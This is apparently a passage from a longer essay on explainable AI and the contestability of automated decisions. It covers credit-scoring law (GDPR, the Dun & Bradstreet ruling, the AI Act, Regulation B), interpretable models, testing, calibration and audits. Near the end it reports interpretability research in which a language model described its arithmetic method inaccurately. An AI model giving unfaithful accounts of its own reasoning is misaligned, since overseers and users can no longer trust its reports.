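For the loan applicant whom the bank refused with a score of 16, understanding the decision means learning that the bank's model used income and savings and that both were too low. Recourse means getting a different decision next time, for example by saving another $3,500. Contesting the decision means arguing that it was wrong and that the bank should reverse it. If the bank recorded the applicant's $5,000 in savings as $1,000, the correct score is 32, and the applicant should get the loan without saving more.

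*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) treats recourse and contesting as opposites. For example, when a bank refuses a loan, an applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the bank judged correctly and tries to become someone who would repay, while an applicant who contests the refusal claims to be such a person already.

The two purposes also require information about different features. Advice has to concern something a person can change, whereas evidence of discrimination usually concerns race, sex or age. Huang and Grote therefore conclude that we can't expect a single counterfactual to serve both.

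### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

In the leading European case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025), a mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrets protected it from disclosing anything more. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated *very good* credit.

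In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had infringed the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. CK received nothing further, so she asked a court in Vienna to enforce the ruling. That court's expert thought the agency should disclose the data it had used about her, its formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to give CK a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check what it disclosed. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

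Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 lets them ask for a human to intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. The Court of Justice read the two articles together and held that people have a genuine right to an explanation, mainly so that they can use their rights under Article 22.

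The provider must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in a form the person can understand. A complex formula is not enough, nor is a detailed description of every step. The model's complexity does not excuse the provider from this duty. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which is not binding, adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the provider used and how.

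The Court also said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, and is the strongest legal support so far for counterfactual explanations. But it is a suggestion to one national court about one kind of profiling. It doesn't establish that a single counterfactual, chosen by the provider, is always enough, since a counterfactual can leave out data that the model used.

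The words "actually applied" seem to rule out post-hoc explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In CK's case, the Court held that the agency had to explain how it reached the assessment that led to the refusal, including why that assessment differed from the favourable score. A separate part of Article 15 lets CK check that the agency's data about her are correct. But the Court did not adopt the expert's proposal that she receive other scores to check the explanation itself.

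A provider also cannot refuse to explain a decision simply because of trade secrets. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the affected person may see. The GDPR therefore overrides an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. This partly makes up for the applicant's lack of access, since someone independent can examine the information. But the dispute must first reach the authority or a court, and few people will litigate over a €10 phone contract.

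### The AI Act, consumer credit and US law

It is uncertain whether the GDPR's right to an explanation applies when a human makes the final decision, though Freiesleben and colleagues note that the Court of Justice read "decision" broadly in a 2023 case on credit scoring. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output, even if a human is involved. It applies to most of the systems listed in Annex III, which includes uses in employment, education and access to essential services. People can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

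Article 86 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, the date the Act became generally applicable according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It may have no practical effect yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. It did not change the date for Article 86, but according to a Council of the EU document on the original proposal, no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. That document predates the final text, so a court could disagree.

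The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that kept its old scoring system without significant design changes might therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86.

Borrowers in the EU have a more specific right under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether someone can repay, Article 18 entitles that person to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. They can also give their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. Since a directive works through national laws, what a borrower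 can demand in December 2026 depends on whether their country has passed its law on time.

US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether or not they use a model. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell applicants they can request them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can therefore list "length of residence" without stating that it was too short.

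The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These averages are different reference inputs, so they can produce different reasons for the same refusal. In the notice, the lender doesn't have to say which average it used or what change would lead to approval.

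### Errors near a person's case

A faithful explanation can look absurd to a refused applicant. In an example Freiesleben and colleagues give from German credit data, a model refused someone who asked for 1,344 Deutschmarks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive coefficient. Most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get and two nearly identical applications to receive the same decision.

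The applicant could reasonably conclude that the model has made a mistake, but not that it was wrong to refuse the application. If both applications deserve the same decision, the mistake may have been approving the larger loan.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general point with a model that uses one feature, x, between 0 and 1. The true probability that an applicant repays is x, and the lender wants to approve everyone whose probability is above 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x for values below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest. Here are four applicants:

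| x (true probability of repayment) | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | Refuse | Approve |

The applicant at 0.20 learns that the model would have approved someone at 0.26. Neither should get a loan, so the counterfactual has exposed a wrong approval at 0.26, but the refusal at 0.20 was right. The applicant at 0.80 has an equally close counterfactual, at 0.74, but this refusal was wrong. The distance to the counterfactual therefore does not show which refusal was wrong.

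Near the applicant at 0.60, the model's estimate falls as x rises, which is the wrong direction. LIME can pick up this wrong sign, but the sign shows only that the model's estimates are off, not that any decision is. The model correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, including this applicant.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of error. A higher row in the table gives stronger grounds for reversing a decision:

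| Level | What is wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges the person, as when a bank refuses someone who would repay | Relevant facts that the model didn't consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not the one that the person's true features justify at the bank's chosen level of risk | Incorrect data; equally good models that disagree |
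| Somewhere contestability | The model decides at least one similar case wrongly | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for at least one similar case | A LIME coefficient with the wrong sign |

An anchor is a rule, such as "no checking account and a loan of more than 31 months", that nearly always leads the model to the same decision in similar cases. The rule conflicts with intuition if the applicant also has something that ought to be enough for approval, such as large savings.

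Even the two lower levels require the intuition to be correct. If it is wrong, the conflict proves nothing about the model. For example, a lender can justifiably treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign a loan contract. Similarly, higher income usually makes repayment more likely, but very high incomes can come with irregular self-employment.

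The German credit example is extreme because the researchers let a decision tree grow without limit and then picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. The tree was right on 68% of the test cases, while approving everyone would have been right on about 70%. A bank would be unlikely to use such a tree, so jumps this strange are probably rarer in practice. The logical argument still holds for any model that makes mistakes. A strange explanation can make it more likely that something went wrong in the person's own case, which is a reason to review the decision, but it doesn't prove an error.

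### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues use the bank's own standards to decide what evidence should be enough to reverse a refusal. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, within a level of risk it has chosen. If an applicant can show that a refusal goes against these aims, the bank should reverse it without any argument about whether the aims are good.

Incorrect data are the clearest case. If the bank recorded savings of $1,000 instead of $5,000, the applicant can prove the true figure and ask the bank to rerun its model. The bank could object only by questioning the model it relies on. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data behind a decision and test a limited number of alternative inputs.

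**Disagreement between equally good models** is a subtler kind of evidence. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, and models that perform equally well can disagree about one person. Suppose a bank trains 20 such models, of which 12 refuse the applicant and 8 approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 8 of the 20 are wrong about this applicant. In general, the chance that a randomly drawn model decides the case wrongly is at least

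min(share that approve, share that refuse),

which is 40% here. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that providers report this figure, using models drawn at random so that nobody can select the ones that agree.

The figure is the chance of error before anyone knows which decision the drawn model will make. It doesn't mean that a refusal has at least a 40% chance of being wrong, since all 12 refusals could be correct. The disagreement shows that the outcome depended partly on luck, which is a good reason for a human to review the case. It is much weaker evidence that the applicant should get the loan, and I would rank it below incorrect data, although the paper ranks them equally.

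**Overruling evidence** is relevant facts that the model did not use. A student flagged by cheating-detection software can produce drafts and a version history. A borrower who was refused a loan might have a signed contract for a better job. Such evidence comes closest to showing that the decision was wrong about the person, but somebody has to judge how much it changes the probability, because the model has no input for it. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to end in negotiation.

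They support it with a theorem that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, if the probabilities are correct. This holds when the threshold is 50%, but not for every threshold. Suppose a bank approves people with more than an 80% chance of repaying, and 100 applicants each have an 85% chance. It approves them all and expects 15 bad loans. New evidence then shows that half have a 75% chance and half a 95% chance. The bank refuses the first half and now expects 37.5 wrong refusals and 2.5 bad loans, or 40 mistakes instead of 15. But an 80% threshold makes sense if a bad loan costs the bank four times as much as a wrong refusal, and in that case its expected cost falls from the equivalent of 60 wrong refusals to 47.5. The argument for considering all the evidence therefore still holds if it is about the bank's costs rather than the number of wrong decisions.

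Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to much of this evidence. On their reading, the right to express a point of view would cover additional facts, and the right to an explanation could include testing alternative inputs or learning how far equally good models disagree. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment supports the right to check one's data and is favourable to providing information about alternative inputs. It doesn't mention comparisons between models, so that part of their reading remains untested. They concede that this could be expensive and expose company secrets, but reply that if a provider can't support people who contest its decisions, automating those decisions may not be appropriate.

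### The case for counterfactuals, and a modified approach

Counterfactuals have several advantages for affected people. A provider can usually generate one with little computation and without access to the model's internals, and a single counterfactual reveals little about how the model works. Huang and Grote add that people learn in childhood to reason about what might have been, whereas few learn to read a chart of Shapley values. A counterfactual can also tell people what to change, which matters more to many refused applicants than an argument about the past decision.

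Huang and Grote also set a lower standard for contesting a decision than Freiesleben and colleagues do. They require only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. A strange counterfactual may well be enough for a review, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to.

Counterfactuals are most useful in cases of discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that the employer's model would have offered an interview to an otherwise identical white applicant, that alone is a reason to demand a review, even if nobody has established who would have done the job better. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical grounds aside, so their argument about nearby errors doesn't count against this use.

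The relevant counterfactual need not be the one with the smallest change. Huang and Grote imagine a rejected applicant, Kenji, for whom the smallest sufficient change is another year of experience. If he would also have got the job had he been white, he should be able to use that fact, however distance is measured. An employer that chooses what to disclose could tell him only about the experience. Checking race and sex one at a time isn't enough, since a model might reject a black woman, a white woman and a black man but accept a white man. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations of changes to check.

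Sometimes a person needs further knowledge to use a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. It would have helped him to learn that a better test score would have got him an interview, but he also needed to connect his score with his condition and show that the condition didn't affect his work. He had job reports that could support his claim about his work, but another applicant with the same score and counterfactual might not have had such evidence.

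Counterfactuals are a poor tool for finding errors in the data. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual that mentions the ratio could alert her, because she would see that she already meets the requirement, but one about her savings would not. It is simpler to show her the record and ask whether it is right.

Huang and Grote therefore propose letting affected people choose which counterfactuals to test. A person could submit a limited number of altered applications and see the model's decision on each, instead of receiving a single counterfactual. Behm, for example, could test a higher personality score, then a different race. This makes it harder for a provider to show only harmless counterfactuals, and it lets people use what they know about their own circumstances. Case workers with legal, statistical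 and subject knowledge would help them decide what to test, much as a doctor asks about possible causes of a headache that the patient wouldn't have thought to mention.

Queries are limited because each answer reveals something about the model, and possibly about the people in its training data. If the answers included scores, anyone who knew that the bank's formula had the form a + bx + cs + dxs could use four well-chosen queries to recover the formula itself, 3x + xs. Answers of only "approved" or "refused" reveal less, but an applicant with unlimited queries could still trace the threshold. A tight limit protects the bank, but it also makes the applicant more likely to run out of queries before finding the fault.

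Case workers are also expensive, which removes much of the cost advantage that made counterfactuals attractive. Huang and Grote accept this. They offer their scheme as one possible arrangement, without claiming that the law should require it, and do not test it on real applicants. A trial could plant known errors in a set of decisions and compare how many people find them when given one counterfactual, ten queries of their own, or a case worker's help.

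## Other grounds for trusting a model

Besides reading explanations, a bank that wants to know whether its model is reliable can replace it with one simple enough to understand directly, or test it on cases chosen to expose faults. Organisations that use feature attributions seem to treat them as one check among several.

### How widely organisations use explanations

Attribution is routine in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) surveyed 118 firms and found that 81% of those using AI used some explanation method. Feature importance rankings (72%) and Shapley values (64%) were the most common. More firms (88%) monitored accuracy or similar measures. These are shares of firms, so a firm that explains one of its fifty models counts the same as a firm that explains all of them. The survey also doesn't show whether any firm rejected a model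 because of an explanation.

The most common type of model in 2024 was gradient boosting, which builds collections of decision trees. TreeSHAP computes feature attributions for these quickly and exactly, but the mix of models is changing. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that generative AI made up 56% of all systems in the October 2026 survey. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material, and a bank can't run TreeSHAP on a supplier's model if the supplier won't give it access to the trees. Only about half of the firms that answered the full survey reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews.

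EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* describes a 2026 survey of 300 executives, most of whom said they would consider less transparent AI if it performed better. They may not adopt it, and SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI, sponsored the research.

Explanations are much rarer in medical research. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found them in only 18.8% of studies, mostly as Grad-CAM maps. The dental studies reviewed in *From Algorithmic Performance to Clinical Translation* also rarely included them and concentrated on how well models performed on outside data.

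Published testing of AI medical devices is also limited. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by 2023. Sample sizes were available for 46.7% of them, a bias assessment for 8.7%, and patient demographics for 4.5%. A later census gives its main finding in its title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more evidence than they published, but hospitals can't base their choice of device on evidence they haven't seen.

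### What regulators ask for

American bank regulators mainly emphasize testing. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, recommends checking whether a model's design is sound, whether its outputs match later outcomes, and whether it still works as conditions change. Interpretability measures and comparisons with other models are among the options for judging the design. The guidance is not enforceable, and it excludes generative AI.

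Insurance supervisors give attribution a larger role. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, summarise international guidance under which insurers could make the use of a complex model conditional on tools such as Shapley values or LIME. Where the risks are high or the tools are inadequate, the insurer could use a simpler model instead. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that these tools can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. They suggest that regulators could accept some poorly explained models that perform better, with safeguards. For example, if a model helps determine how much capital a bank must hold, the regulator could set a floor under the result, which would work even if everybody had misunderstood the model.

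At roundtables held by the Bank of England (2026), several participants from firms said that the traditional emphasis on how inputs map to outputs was no longer tenable for increasingly complex models. They preferred testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. Their firms would have to produce the explanations, so they have a stake in the question.

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices also emphasises performance. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, it refers to repeatability studies, subgroup analysis, and measures such as sensitivity and specificity. Blue Goat Cyber, a security company, notes that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Separate legal duties to explain decisions to the people they affect still apply.

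### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should build models people can follow for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She reasons that an explanation that reproduced the black box perfectly would itself be the model, and nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which.

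Rudin's argument works well against LIME, which fits a second model to imitate the first. It works less well against exact Shapley values or a counterfactual, which correctly states the model's output for one other input. These explanations are weak because they leave most of the model's behaviour unknown. Rudin's conclusion still holds, because a reader can work out all of an interpretable model's behaviour from the model itself.

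An interpretable model can be a short list of rules, a small decision tree, or a points system that a clerk could add up by hand. Another popular kind is the generalised additive model,

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d),

in which each feature has its own curve and the score is the sum. Users can look at every curve. Developers can add a few terms for pairs of features and plot those too. The bank's formula, 3x + xs, is a model of this kind with one pair, and is a black box only because the bank keeps it secret.

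Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. On data from Florida, a rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. Defendants can see that the list uses age and sex, though they may well object to it.

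Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) reports that Google replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires. Rudin says the model rated dangerously bad air as good.

### How much accuracy interpretable models give up

On tabular data, interpretable models usually lose little accuracy compared with black-box models. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues predicted which pneumonia patients would die. An additive model with some pairwise interactions had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy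 and interpretability.

Rudin offers a reason to expect this. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular dataset has an accurate simple model. Losing half a percentage point of accuracy on 100,000 loan decisions means 500 more mistakes, which a bank might reasonably refuse to accept. Rudin also makes a milder proposal, that anyone who introduces a black box should report the accuracy of an interpretable alternative. It's hard to see a good objection to this, since it would at least show how much accuracy the alternative gives up.

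The pneumonia model also shows the benefit of a readable model. Its curves showed that asthma *lowered* a patient's risk of dying. This pattern was real in the data, because hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed people. The mistake would have improved the model's score on ordinary test data. But a doctor could see it in the curves, and the developers could remove the asthma term without changing the rest of the model.

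However, somebody still has to inspect a readable model, and they may miss its faults. Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists, six of whom were reading an additive model, and the group missed three quarters of the planted faults. An additive model with 500 curves is also too large for a person to read in practice.

### Images and language

Rudin's argument is harder to apply when individual inputs have no meaning on their own. Nobody can say what the brightness of a single pixel in a scan should contribute to a diagnosis, so an additive model of pixels would be inaccurate and useless to a reader.

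Researchers at Duke proposed a compromise in *This Looks Like That* (2019). Their network identifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a particular wing or beak, and adding up the similarities. The addition is easy to follow, but a neural network still computes the similarities, and a user who learns that two beaks matched can't tell whether the match came from their shape, their colour or the background.

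Language tasks have even fewer interpretable alternatives. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) writes that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree" and proposes restricting what the language model does. In a claim for benefits, it would extract facts such as income and residency from the documents. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, would then do the reasoning. Experts would specify the network beforehand, and a claimant could challenge a particular fact or connection in it.

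This division of labour is sensible for decisions with explicit criteria. If the language model misread a payslip, the claimant would see the wrong income and could correct it. But the proposal is conceptual, and Leonelli concedes that translating ordinary language into the network's variables is unsolved. It would also be little help with tasks that have no fixed list of variables, such as summarising a contract.

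Rudin's rule suits loans, bail and most medical risk scores. For X-rays and text, the choice is often between a black box and no model, and the user needs some other reason to trust the black box.

### Testing the model directly

Direct tests measure a model's behaviour without requiring anyone to interpret an explanation. The simplest is to measure performance by subgroup. A model that is right for 90% of patients overall might be right for 92% of the majority but only 72% of a minority that makes up a tenth of patients.

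These tests need more data than people tend to collect. Among the FDA-cleared devices that reported a sample size, the median was 300 patients. Suppose a tenth of those 300 belong to a minority group and a fifth of that group, or six people, have the disease. If the device finds five of them, its sensitivity for the group is 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to almost 100%. With so few cases, the manufacturer could truthfully report no significant difference between groups even if the device were much less sensitive for the minority.

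**Testing on data from new sites** can reveal shortcuts that nobody has thought of, as happened with the COVID-19 networks, but a fall in accuracy doesn't identify the cause.

**Targeted queries**, which change one feature and rerun the model, identify causes of the model's output. A theorem supports their use, while another counts against SHAP and integrated gradients.

### Testing for a hospital tag

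Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a network uses the tag printed on its X-rays to predict disease. The images also carry the hospital's logo. Three hypothetical networks score the same tagged image. The first adds 4 points to the disease score if it detects the tag, the second adds 4 if it detects either the tag or the logo, and the third ignores both.

| Network | Change when the tag is removed | Change when both are removed | Shapley value of the tag, reference with neither | Shapley value of the tag, reference from the same hospital |
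|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the tag | −4 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Uses the tag or the logo | 0 | −4 | 2 | 0 |
| Ignores both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing only the tag wrongly clears the second network. Shapley values reveal the fault if the reference image has neither mark, so attribution can outperform a careless test. But attribution can also be done carelessly. If the reference image comes from the same hospital, Shapley values wrongly clear all three networks.

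These Shapley values are exact, which favors attribution. With real X-rays, the hospital would probably use a heat map, and Clark and colleagues found that such maps highlighted a watermark even for networks trained on images without watermarks. If the map highlighted the tag, that would be a reason to test whether the model relies on it.

To test this, the hospital could take 300 X-rays of healthy patients without the tag, paste the tag in, and count how many predictions change to "disease". It could then repeat the test with a blank patch of the same size as a control. If the tag changes 240 predictions and the patch changes five, the network uses the tag, and the hospital also knows roughly how much damage this does. If the tag changes none, the hospital can be 95% confident that it would change fewer than 1% of predictions on similar images, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. A heat map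 can't support this kind of statement. The hospital should also check the scores, because a tag can change a score without moving it past the threshold.

### Confidence scores and abstention

Even a well-tested model makes mistakes, and it would be useful to know which predictions to doubt. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right:

Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p.

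A well-calibrated model is correct on 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence. Guo and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the networks of the time were badly overconfident, but that adjusting a single number after training fixed much of the problem.

Calibration lets a model abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a calibrated network reads 1,000 X-rays, 600 with 98% confidence and 400 with 70%. It gets 588 + 280 = 868 right. If it passes the 400 doubtful ones to a radiologist, it makes only 12 mistakes on the rest. The confidence threshold for abstaining can be calculated from the costs. If a mistake costs $1,000, a radiologist's reading costs $50, and the radiologist is always right, the network should abstain whenever its confidence p is below 95%, because the expected cost of a mistake, (1 − p) · $1,000, is then more than $50.

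Calibration helps with individual decisions more directly than attribution does, since a list of features doesn't show how likely a prediction is to be wrong. But calibration is an average over many predictions. A network that is 90% confident about everyone, and right about 95% of men and 85% of women, is perfectly calibrated if there are as many men as women. Its confidence scores also don't show which predictions to doubt, because they are all the same.

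Calibration can also fail on new kinds of data. Ovadia and colleagues, in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), found that good calibration on familiar data did not guarantee good calibration on shifted data. A network that relies on the hospital's tag may be right at that hospital and wrong at the next one, with equally high confidence at both. Abstention therefore offers poor protection against shortcuts, although it works well for difficult cases.

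### Outside audits

All these tests are more convincing when someone other than the model's seller runs them. The Federal Reserve guidance calls for "effective challenge" by people with enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to report them, and enough standing to get something changed. An outside auditor can see things that no customer can, such as training data, and test far more cases than a refused applicant could.

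How much an auditor can establish depends on access to the model's code and data, which suppliers may withhold even from the bank that uses the model. An auditor who can only submit inputs can still run targeted queries, but can't check whether the test cases were in the training data. The results also apply only to the version tested, which the supplier may replace within a month.

New York City's experience with audits is discouraging. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual independent audit comparing selection rates by sex and race. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because employers had wide discretion to decide whether it covered them, but that discretion is a large part of the problem. The required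 audit also covers only group differences in selection, so a tool that picked candidates at random would pass.

### Analysing a network's internal mechanisms

Attribution connects a network's inputs to its outputs, while mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations in between. Researchers look for patterns of activity that correspond to a concept, such as "hospital tag", then suppress or swap those patterns and see whether the output changes. The intervention is essential because a network can contain information that it doesn't use.

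Examining a model's internals could reveal shortcuts that a query can't easily isolate. For example, a hospital's scanner may leave a faint texture over the whole image that a mask can't remove. If researchers found the internal pattern that responds to the texture, they could switch that pattern off.

Researchers can also use the method to check what a language model writes about itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another computed the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one, the standard school method.

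The method had severe limits. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they traced the computation through a simplified replacement for the network, which may not match the original. The tools have improved since then, but an incomplete search can still miss a harmful mechanism. Finding one is good evidence against a model, but failing to find one doesn't rule it out. The search also requires access to the network's internals and specialists who can analyze them, so a hospital can't do it for itself.

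### What attribution and counterfactuals do best

Every direct test starts with a guess about what to test, and attribution is a good source of guesses. The sepsis network described earlier has 600 features and therefore 179,700 pairs of features, too many for anyone to test them all. A developer can average attributions over a few thousand patients, test the 20 highest-ranked features and their 190 pairs, and add any others that a doctor suspects. If an attribution is misleading, the developer wastes one test. The consequences could be much worse for a hospital that approved a model because of the same attribution.

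Attribution can also lead a reader to the sentence that a language model's answer is based on, and the reader can then check that sentence without trusting the attribution score.

Counterfactuals are the natural choice when someone wants to know what change would alter a decision. A refused applicant can't work out how much more to save from the bank's error rate, its calibration or an auditor's certificate. Even if the bank published the formula 3x + xs, many applicants would need someone to work out that $4,500 is enough.
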